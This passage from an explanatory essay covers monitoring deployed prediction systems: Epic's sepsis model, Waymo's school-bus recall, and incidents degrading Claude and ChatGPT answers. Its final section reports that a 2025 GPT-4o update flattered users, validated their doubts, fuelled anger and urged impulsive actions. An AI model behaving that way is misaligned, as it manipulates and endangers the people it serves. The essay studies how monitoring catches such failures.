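The deeper dispute was about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated the onset to when a clinician acted, such as by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by flagging patients whose sepsis clinicians have already recognised. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one.

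A later study shows how much the definition matters. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts without showing staff the scores. They then judged the same scores by three definitions:

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
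|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

Timing mattered even more. When the researchers kept only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis, the AUC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. An auditor who compares two hospitals or two years has to keep the sepsis definition and the timing of the scores the same, or a change in record-keeping will look like a change in the model.

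Epic's original sepsis model still has a poor record. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that it caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments in 2023, with a median warning time of zero minutes. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports on a 2026 review of 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients, which found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models.

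The second version, which each hospital system can tune on its own records, is better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. But when they set the threshold to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another system's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the original version.

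### The first weeks of COVID-19

In April 2020, the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of hospital patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

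Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many low-risk patients, but that can explain only part of the rise. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts would have been 14% of the patients who remained. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than usual, or who had a disease that resembled sepsis.

The researchers did not measure whether the alerts were right. The model may have become less accurate, or the hospital may have been full of very sick people whom it correctly identified. Alert counts alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

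### Three kinds of drift

Let x stand for a patient's recorded data and y for the outcome. The frequency of each combination is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

where P(x) describes which patients arrive and P(y | x) is the risk of sepsis for a patient with a given record. Either part can change, and so can P(y), the overall frequency of sepsis. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, sorts drift by what an auditor can see before the outcomes arrive. The examples are illustrations.

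| What changes | Example | Visible without outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, P(x) | The hospital cancels planned operations | Yes |
| Outcome frequency, P(y) | A dangerous infection spreads through the wards | Partly |
| Relation, P(y \| x) | A new virus causes the same fever and fast breathing without sepsis | No, if the inputs look the same |

These kinds of drift often occur together, as they probably did in 2020, but each can affect a model differently. Suppose a model catches 33% of sepsis cases and correctly ignores 83% of other patients, as the original Epic model did in Michigan. If 7% of patients have sepsis, about 13% of its alerts are correct. If sepsis becomes half as common and nothing else changes, only about 7% are correct. Staff would see about twice as many false alarms for each correct alert, even though the model distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without it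 as well as before.

### Detecting drift without outcomes

Outcomes are often missing when a monitoring team needs them, so teams commonly watch for drift instead, according to Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 works. One common measure is the population stability index, which raised so many false alarms in small batches of census records. For each bin of values, it compares the recent share with the earlier one, and then adds up the results:

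Index = Σ (new share − old share) × log(new share / old share)

The pandemic figures divide patients into two bins, those with an alert and those without. The share with an alert rose from 0.094 to 0.205, and the share without fell from 0.906 to 0.795. The first bin contributes about 0.087 and the second about 0.015, for a total of 0.10.

The change more than doubled the alert rate and led one hospital to switch the system off, but the index would have stayed below the usual alarm threshold of 0.2. The alert rate would have had to reach about 26% to cross it. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the change, which has a z-score of about 20. Splitting the scores into more bins can raise the index but never lower it, so a check on the full range of scores might have crossed the threshold.

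Other detectors compare all the inputs at once. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) split the training, reference and new data into small batches. They measure how far each reference batch and each new batch lies from a training batch, then test whether the new batches are farther away on average. Working in batches makes the calculation much faster on large datasets.

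None of these detectors measures accuracy. If a hospital cancels planned operations and the risk for each kind of patient stays the same, the shift in inputs sets off the alarm, but each score still corresponds to the same risk. A change in risk without a change in inputs is more dangerous. If patients with a certain record used to have a 20% risk of sepsis and now have a 5% risk, the inputs and scores can look the same as before. Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 card transactions with artificial drift. A combination of indicators detected every shift in the inputs, but none of the changes that affected only the relation between inputs and fraud.

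Another approach estimates accuracy from the model's risk scores. If a model gives 100 flagged patients an average risk of 30%, the auditor expects about 30 real cases among them. This works only while the model remains calibrated, which is what the auditor needs to find out. Drift detection can therefore prompt an early investigation, but it can't replace outcome data. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes separate statistical tests for shifts in the data and for falls in performance.

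### How delay adds to the harm

When a model suddenly gets worse, the harm before anyone corrects it is roughly

Harm = excess error rate × decisions per day × (outcome delay + detection time + repair time)

Suppose a hospital network scores 400 emergency patients a day, of whom 12 (3%) have sepsis. Its model normally misses 40% of the sepsis cases. Then a software update corrupts one of the inputs, and the model misses 55%. It now misses an additional 1.8 cases a day, which adds errors to 0.45% of all decisions.

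The network doesn't learn who had sepsis until staff finish coding the records, 30 days later. A CUSUM chart with a threshold of 4.5 would then need about 85 sepsis cases on average, or seven days' worth, to raise the alarm. Repairing and retesting the model takes another 14 days.

| Situation | Days until corrected | Additional missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 51 | 92 |
| Detection takes half as long | 47.5 | 86 |
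| Outcomes arrive after 5 days | 26 | 47 |
| Staff return to an older screening method within a day of the alarm | 38 | 68 |

In this example, a better statistical test would help far less than faster record-keeping or a fallback that staff can use immediately. Clinicians would notice some of the missed patients anyway, so the last column overstates the harm. For gradual drift, the formula should use the average excess over the period.

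A hospital with only one sepsis case a day would need 12 weeks to collect 85 cases, but about 13 additional patients are missed at either hospital while the cases accumulate. Adding the other 44 days brings the smaller hospital's total to about 19.

Outcomes take longer to arrive in other settings. Solozobov reports that card-fraud labels arrive after days or weeks, and some clinical outcomes after months or years. In regulated finance, testing and approving a replacement can extend the time between suspecting a problem and confirming it to six months or more.

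### Early signs in place of outcomes

A hospital can shorten the delay by tracking an earlier event, such as an order for a blood culture or antibiotics, but these can be inaccurate proxies for sepsis. *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* simulated alerts on past records. Within 48 hours of the first alert, 23.9% of flagged patients had cultures taken and 13.2% received anti-infective drugs, but only 6.9% developed sepsis.

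Nobody saw those simulated alerts, so they couldn't affect care. In live use, an alert can produce the early sign. If a hospital tells nurses to take a culture after every alert, the share of alerts followed by a culture will rise to nearly 100%, even if the model is worthless.

The same problem can affect the final outcome. Under the Sepsis-3 definition that Wong and colleagues used in 2026, a patient counts as having sepsis only if a clinician ordered both a culture and antibiotics. Alerts that prompt such orders could create the cases they predicted and make the model look more accurate. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model went live, and the hospitals had already used alerts from the old one. That makes a large distortion less likely, but the alerts could still have changed which patients got the label, and the figures omit untreated sepsis.

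A hospital can reduce these risks by using early signs only to decide when to investigate, and by having doctors who have not seen the scores review a random sample of records.

### Alerts that prevent what they predict

An alert can also look like a false alarm because it prompted treatment that prevented the predicted outcome. Suppose a model scores 10,000 patients for the risk of septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis, and flags 1,000. Without extra treatment, 300 of the flagged patients and 100 of the others would go into shock. Staff give extra treatment to 800 of the flagged patients, which prevents 120 of the 300 cases.

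| | Without extra treatment | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who go into shock | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |
| Shock cases the model had flagged | 300 of 400 (75%) | 180 of 280 (64%) |

The predictions are the same in both columns, but the model appears worse as treatment improves, so an auditor may advise the hospital to abandon an alert that saves lives. Retraining on the recorded outcomes is also risky, because the new model may classify these patients as low risk and stop flagging them.

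This effect, in which a prediction changes the outcome it predicts, is called performativity. It can also make a prediction come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts death. If doctors respond to a high score by withdrawing life-saving treatment, the patient dies and the prediction looks correct. An auditor who only compares predictions with outcomes would count that as a success.

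Bail decisions leave some outcomes unobserved. Here every patient has an outcome, but for treated patients it isn't the one the model predicted. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports simulations in which raising the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points distorted the measured share of correct alerts by about 65% and the measured share of cases caught by about 40%.

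### Withholding some alerts

The most direct remedy is to hide the alerts for a random group of patients and compare their scores with their outcomes. Staff still treat these patients as they see fit, so the comparison measures how well the model predicts what would happen without its alerts.

The harm done by withholding alerts depends on how much the alerts help patients. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that patients' risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system. The studies covered various systems, and the alerts may not account for all of the difference. Suppose that alerts reduce deaths among patients with sepsis from 15% to 12%. To measure the share of correct alerts to within 5 percentage points when the true share is 20%, a hospital would have to withhold about 250 alerts. About 50 of these would concern patients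 with sepsis, one or two of whom would die because the alert was withheld.

The objection is much weaker for a model that has never been shown to help. In that case, a randomized comparison could also show whether the alerts save lives, but detecting a fall in mortality from 15% to 12% with 80% power requires about 2,000 patients with sepsis in each group.

Dutta and colleagues ran a model silently before launch and found no drift over almost six months. This deprived no patients of alerts, because the alerts were not yet in use. But a silent trial cannot show whether the model will drift in later years, and Wong and colleagues could not run one at their four health systems, which already depended on sepsis alerts for patient care.

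### Monitoring the patients who were not treated

An auditor can instead follow only the patients who received ordinary care. In the example above, staff left 200 flagged patients untreated. If those patients were typical of everyone flagged, about 60 would go into shock, and the auditor would find the true rate of 30%. If staff left them untreated because they looked well, the rate would be too low.

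Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that a CUSUM chart on such patients can still be valid if it tracks the risk at each score instead of overall accuracy. One of two assumptions has to hold:

- Among patients with the same score and other recorded characteristics, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment.
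- Treatment decisions do distort the risk among untreated patients, but by a constant amount, so the distortion cancels out when the auditor compares one period with another.

Neither assumption can be checked from the untreated patients' records alone. Clinicians who lose trust in a model may start to rely more on their own judgement, which breaks the second assumption just when the model is failing. In the worst simulated case, this reduced the chance of detecting the failure by 30%.

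Too much trust in the model can delay the detection of its errors. In one set of simulations, staff treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the model's errors were concentrated among high-risk patients, detection took much longer because hardly any of those patients remained in the monitored group. The researchers suggest training staff not to over-rely on the model or, where ethical, randomly withholding its advice for some patients.

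They also tried the chart on past records of a model that predicts nausea after surgery. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and traced the change to about May, during the pandemic. A version of the model retrained after every ten patients showed no such shift. The researchers used different patients for retraining and monitoring, because using the same ones for both could bias the test.

### Choosing what to monitor

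Withholding alerts does not always speed up detection. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors could arrange an early follow-up appointment or send the patient home without one. The researchers compared three things to monitor:

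1. The average share of correct predictions.
2. The same share within subgroups chosen in advance.
3. Whether the predicted risks were too extreme in any of the monitored groups.

They tested each method both with patients randomly assigned to follow-up and with doctors free to choose who got it. Checking for extreme predictions was consistently the most powerful of the valid methods, and it worked about equally well without random assignment. It also doesn't require estimating how likely each patient was to get follow-up. But the result is harder to interpret, and an alarm may reflect a small group of patients for whom the model was never well calibrated.

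Subgroup monitoring helped most when the auditor had named the affected group in advance. Random assignment helped when the model became worse at predicting outcomes with follow-up, which doctors seldom arranged, but slowed detection when the model became worse at predicting outcomes without follow-up. A simple chart that ignored the effect of predictions on outcomes was sometimes the fastest method and sometimes among the slowest.

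### Correcting for the treatment

Ansari and colleagues instead estimate what would have happened without the model. If the model's only influence on care is through its alerts, then

True share of correct alerts = recorded share − (effect of the model on the outcome rate / share of patients flagged)

In the septic shock example, treatment prevented 120 cases among 10,000 patients, so the effect is −0.012. The model flagged a tenth of patients, so the formula gives 0.18 + 0.012/0.1 = 0.30, or 30%.

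In practice the hospital has to estimate the 120 prevented cases by multiplying the estimated effect of treatment by the increase in the number of people treated. If it assumed 80 instead, the corrected figure would be only 26%. The estimate also fails if doctors choose whom to treat for reasons missing from the records. The method has worked in simulations, but it allows only one prediction per patient, while Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes.

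### Testing whether predictions change outcomes at all

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test that an organisation can run before it trains a model. The organisation assigns each case a positive or negative prediction by coin toss, lets people respond, and compares the two groups' outcomes with a chi-squared test, a standard test for differences in proportions. Because the predictions are random, they must have caused any real difference in outcomes.

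If a and b are the outcome rates in the two groups, their formula for the number of cases per group at the 5% level is

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

For rates of 30% and 18%, that gives about 97 cases per group, but a test of that size would detect the difference only about half the time. By the formula used for earlier cases, 80% power requires about 195 per group. Small effects can require more cases than an organisation can collect, and Gower-Winter and Krempl call these settings "regions of indistinguishability".

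The test also assumes that predictions affect everyone similarly. If alerts help some patients and harm others, the effects can cancel out. A positive result shows that later accuracy figures need correcting, but it does not show how accurate a model is.

For sepsis, the test could be harder to justify ethically than withholding alerts, because it would falsely reassure staff about some very sick patients. A hospital could limit the test to borderline patients, for whom either message would be defensible, but it would learn little about the patients at highest risk.

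### What US regulators ask for

US oversight falls more on the makers of medical AI than on the hospitals that use it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of problems through its medical device reporting system, which can help track AI after release, according to *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*. These reports depend on somebody noticing that a device has failed. The same review cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved health AI models came with plans for monitoring after deployment.

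Makers can also give the FDA a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a model. *SMART*, a proposed template for documenting clinical AI, points out that the agency's guidance asks makers to document the modifications they make under the plan. This creates a record of deliberate updates but does not reveal drift in an unchanged model.

Hospitals must report their sepsis care under SEP-1, which measures treatment, not the accuracy of alerts. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, published in August 2026, says that hospitals never systematically re-evaluate most of the clinical AI they use, and monitoring is rarely funded and even more rarely mandatory.

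The sample plan in *SMART* shows what a voluntary commitment might look like, with a review every three months and a new validation if the frequency of the outcome shifts by more than 10% or the AUC falls below 0.72. Quarterly reviews would add an average of about 45 days to the detection time, which in the hospital network above means roughly 80 more missed cases. The AUC limit also needs a correction for performativity, because an alert that prevents enough sepsis could lower its own AUC below 0.72.

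## Self-driving cars: how many miles it takes to detect a rare failure

A hospital treats patients with sepsis every week, so it can soon count the cases a model misses, but fatal crashes are much rarer. About one person dies per 100 million miles driven on US roads, so a self-driving car can go a very long way without killing anyone and still be more dangerous than a human driver. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has now driven far enough to show that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But in 2025 its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children, and this problem did not show up in its crash statistics.

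### The rule of three

Suppose every mile carries the same small chance p of a death. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%.

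Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars for the research organisation RAND. At the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a higher US rate of 1.34 for 2022, which would lower the requirement to about 224 million miles.

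Even a car much safer than human drivers can fail this test. A car with half the death rate of human drivers has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance. If one death occurs, the total required rises to about 435 million miles.

Showing that a car is 20% better takes far more driving, because the auditor has to tell two similar rates apart. Let E be the number of deaths human drivers would cause over some distance. The safer car would cause 0.8E on average, with a standard deviation of about √(0.8E). For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, the gap of 0.2E must be about 2.48 standard deviations. (The earlier sample-size formula used 2.80, because it tested for differences in both directions.) Therefore

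0.2E = 2.48 × √(0.8E)

which gives an E of about 123 deaths. Human drivers cause that many in roughly 11 billion miles.

### What Waymo's crash record shows

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Kusano and colleagues published the latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers in 2025. It covers 56.7 million of those miles and sorts crashes into eleven types. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

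Waymo applies the same methods to its newer data. The crash counts and intervals below are calculated from Waymo's published rates, assuming the human rate is known exactly.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
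| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

Waymo's improvement over human drivers varies by crash type. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Some types still have too few crashes to judge. Waymo had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with 13 expected, and chance could explain that difference.

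Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta because it has had none there in 8.6 million miles. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22.

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it does not yet have enough miles for a meaningful comparison. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance.

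### Choosing which human drivers to compare with

The crash rate for human drivers depends heavily on place. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. The company therefore uses police records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so the national rate for 2022 was 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the national crash rate would make its cars look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

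Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police, so it raises the human rate by almost half. This adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

Critics can object that the average human driver is too easy a standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Insurance data weaken the objection about old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers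 of recent models.

Crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by as much as injuries did. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, so empty taxis, which have nobody inside to hurt, don't seem to explain the drop in injuries. Waymo doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo chose the methods and publishes the results, but it must report these crashes to the federal regulator, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculations. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids estimating mileage by comparing only the mix of crash types across all operators. Its results also point to fewer intersection and single-vehicle crashes, though this method cannot measure how often cars crash.

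### How far injuries can stand in for deaths

Soon after the RAND report appeared, Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from becoming fatal, and they work the same way whoever is driving. Martyn Thomas (2016) replied that the comparison holds only if self-driving cars encounter the same conditions as often as human drivers do.

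The saving is enormous. The table uses Waymo's benchmarks for injuries and RAND's figure for deaths.

| Outcome | Miles without one to show the car is no worse | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.8 million | 33 million |
| Serious injury or death | 14 million | 590 million |
| Death | 275 million | 11 billion |

Using injuries as a proxy for deaths assumes that a fall in injuries brings a similar fall in deaths. So far, Waymo's reduction relative to human drivers has been larger for severe crashes than for minor ones. About 1.6% of its injury crashes were serious, compared with 5.7% in the human benchmark. Its cars therefore probably cause fewer deaths on city streets too. This comparison provides little evidence about freeways, where speeds are higher and which the benchmark excludes. It also would not reveal a fault that rarely causes a crash but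 is often fatal when it does.

### How the school-bus failures came to light

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, learned of this from the media and opened an investigation in October. NHTSA had only one report, but it reasoned that other cases were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

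The Atlanta incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review its own footage. Its bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo (FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*), but cameras on the buses had recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo vehicles between 19 August and 14 November. The district had been mailing Waymo tickets for such violations, among more than 6,700 it sent to drivers of all kinds (NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*). Each ticket dealt with one violation, so the pattern became clear only when the district looked at Waymo's violations together.

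Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". Waymo's cars share software, so they keep making the same mistake until the company changes that software.

### What the recall changed

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

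Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated the cars so that staying still for a school bus takes priority. It filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, in December. The company linked only 12 citations to the fault, so some of the 19 passes in Austin may have had other causes. According to The Robot Report, the district complained that five of the 19 passes came after Waymo had said the problem was fixed. All 19 happened before the update had reached every car, so they do not show whether it worked.

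Later incidents are better evidence. School Transportation News reports that Austin had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026. That is five more in about six school weeks, after 19 in the first 12 or so. The weekly rate fell by roughly half, but with so few incidents, a drop that large would happen by chance about one time in six.

At least one of the later failures had a different cause, a remote worker's mistake that the November update could not have prevented. On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

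In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the update (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). That timing doesn't establish that the fix failed, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months and the fleet has driven far more miles since. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next ten, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by 70%. The blog Bot Mutiny (2026) points out that the real total is confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

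### Why the crash rate could not show it

Waymo reported no collisions from the fault, so it didn't appear in any crash count. When parents in Austin complained, the company replied that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human drivers (FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). That figure could be correct without measuring how the cars behave around school buses. Even if one of the passes had injured a child, Waymo's total would have risen only from 183 injury crashes to 184. The overall crash rate hides the problem, just as pooling all jobs hid the hiring tool's disparities.

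A more useful measure is the share of encounters with a stopped school bus in which the car passes illegally, calculated separately for each software release. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without an illegal pass would show that the rate is below about one in 1,000. The district can count only violations, but Waymo could also count encounters from its cars' recordings. Judging whether 19 of 6,700 tickets is a lot would require the same rate for human drivers, because ticket counts don't account for how often each kind of driver met a stopped bus.

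This works only for situations that somebody has thought to count. Waymo has since issued recalls because its cars might enter flooded lanes on faster roads (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)) or closed construction zones on freeways. An auditor could start with the traffic code and count how often each rule applied and how often the cars broke it.

### Whether earlier miles still count after an update

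Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025, a month before it released the faulty software, so those miles could not have revealed the fault.

Waymo nevertheless pools miles from all its releases, because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group. It says researchers do the same when they study other safety technology, such as automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how many crashes Waymo has avoided so far, but it provides weaker evidence about the software now on the road.

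Restarting the mile count with every update would be too strict for rare outcomes. In the first half of 2026, Waymo drove about 3.9 million miles a week, so a release that stays in use for two months covers about 34 million miles. Human drivers would have about 128 injury crashes, seven serious ones and 0.4 deaths over that distance. That is enough to notice if Waymo's injury rate doubles, but not to learn anything about deaths. Reaching 275 million miles would take about 16 months without an update.

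A compromise is to add road miles to the evidence engineers had beforehand. One researcher argues for this in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post, and mentions later work that allows for changes to the car or its use. The researcher concedes that the result depends heavily on how confident the engineers were at the start. That confidence can be misplaced, as in the school-bus fault, where a change to the prediction software altered how an older feature behaved.

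Replaying recorded encounters through new software before its release can catch some of these faults without putting anyone at risk. Waymo says it evaluates every release before deployment, so the August software presumably passed. The tests need to include situations where earlier versions failed. After the release, a control chart of violations per encounter can start from zero. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, but the fix did not reach every car until eight weeks later, after roughly 16 million more miles.

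## Language-model services: faults that show only across many conversations

Anyone with the video can tell whether a car stopped for a school bus, as traffic law requires, but no comparable rule settles whether a chatbot's answer was good enough. Anthropic and OpenAI have each released changes that made their models' answers worse for days or weeks, and each has publicly explained why its tests missed the problem.

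### Three bugs behind one run of complaints

In August and September 2025, three bugs on Anthropic's servers intermittently degraded the answers of its model, Claude, according to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

| Fault | Began | Fix | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | From 4 September | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour |
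| Wrong server settings | 25 August | 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code |
| New code triggered a compiler bug | 25–26 August | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next word |

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late in the month. The routing bug got much worse after engineers made a routine change on 29 August to how they spread traffic across servers, and the share of misrouted requests peaked at 16% two days later.

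The company's tests did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because few requests were misrouted. At a rate of 0.8%, about eight of 1,000 test questions sent through the public service would have been misrouted. If Claude normally got 80% right and failed all eight, its score would have fallen by less than a point, well within the 2.5-point margin of error.

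User ratings would have been little better unless someone broke them down by server. Suppose users rate 5% of correctly routed answers as bad and 15% of misrouted ones. With 0.8% of answers misrouted, the overall rate of bad ratings rises from 5% to 5.08%. By the formula used for earlier cases, detecting that rise takes about 1.2 million ratings before the change and as many after it. Comparing the two kinds of server directly takes about 140 ratings from each. As with the hiring tool, pooling hid the fault, but to separate the ratings an auditor would have had to record which server produced each answer.

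Misrouting also clustered by user, because once a request had gone to a wrong server, that user's follow-up messages tended to go there too. Some users therefore got repeated poor answers while others noticed nothing, so their reports seemed to contradict each other. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis by limiting Anthropic's engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often lacked the examples they needed to reproduce a bug. The company has since written tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and a check for unexpected characters. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service, and to build tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy.

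Users were again ahead of the tests in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. It reversed this on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March it released an update meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once when a user resumed an idle session. A bug deleted it at every turn, so Claude seemed forgetful. The fix came on 10 April.
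- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which harmed Claude's programming. It withdrew the instruction four days later.

Several weeks of internal testing had found nothing wrong with the instruction. Engineers then removed lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a drop of 3%. If that means accuracy fell from 80% to 77%, detecting the drop reliably takes about 2,900 questions per version, or fewer if both versions answer the same questions. Two unrelated internal differences had also made the March bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version.

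### An update that users liked

OpenAI's case is harder, because its measurements were probably accurate. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update that caused GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, to flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time (OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

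Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests. The company also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version while the rest kept the old one, and those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly reported flattery, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the results of the standard tests and the A/B test, and released the update.

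By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

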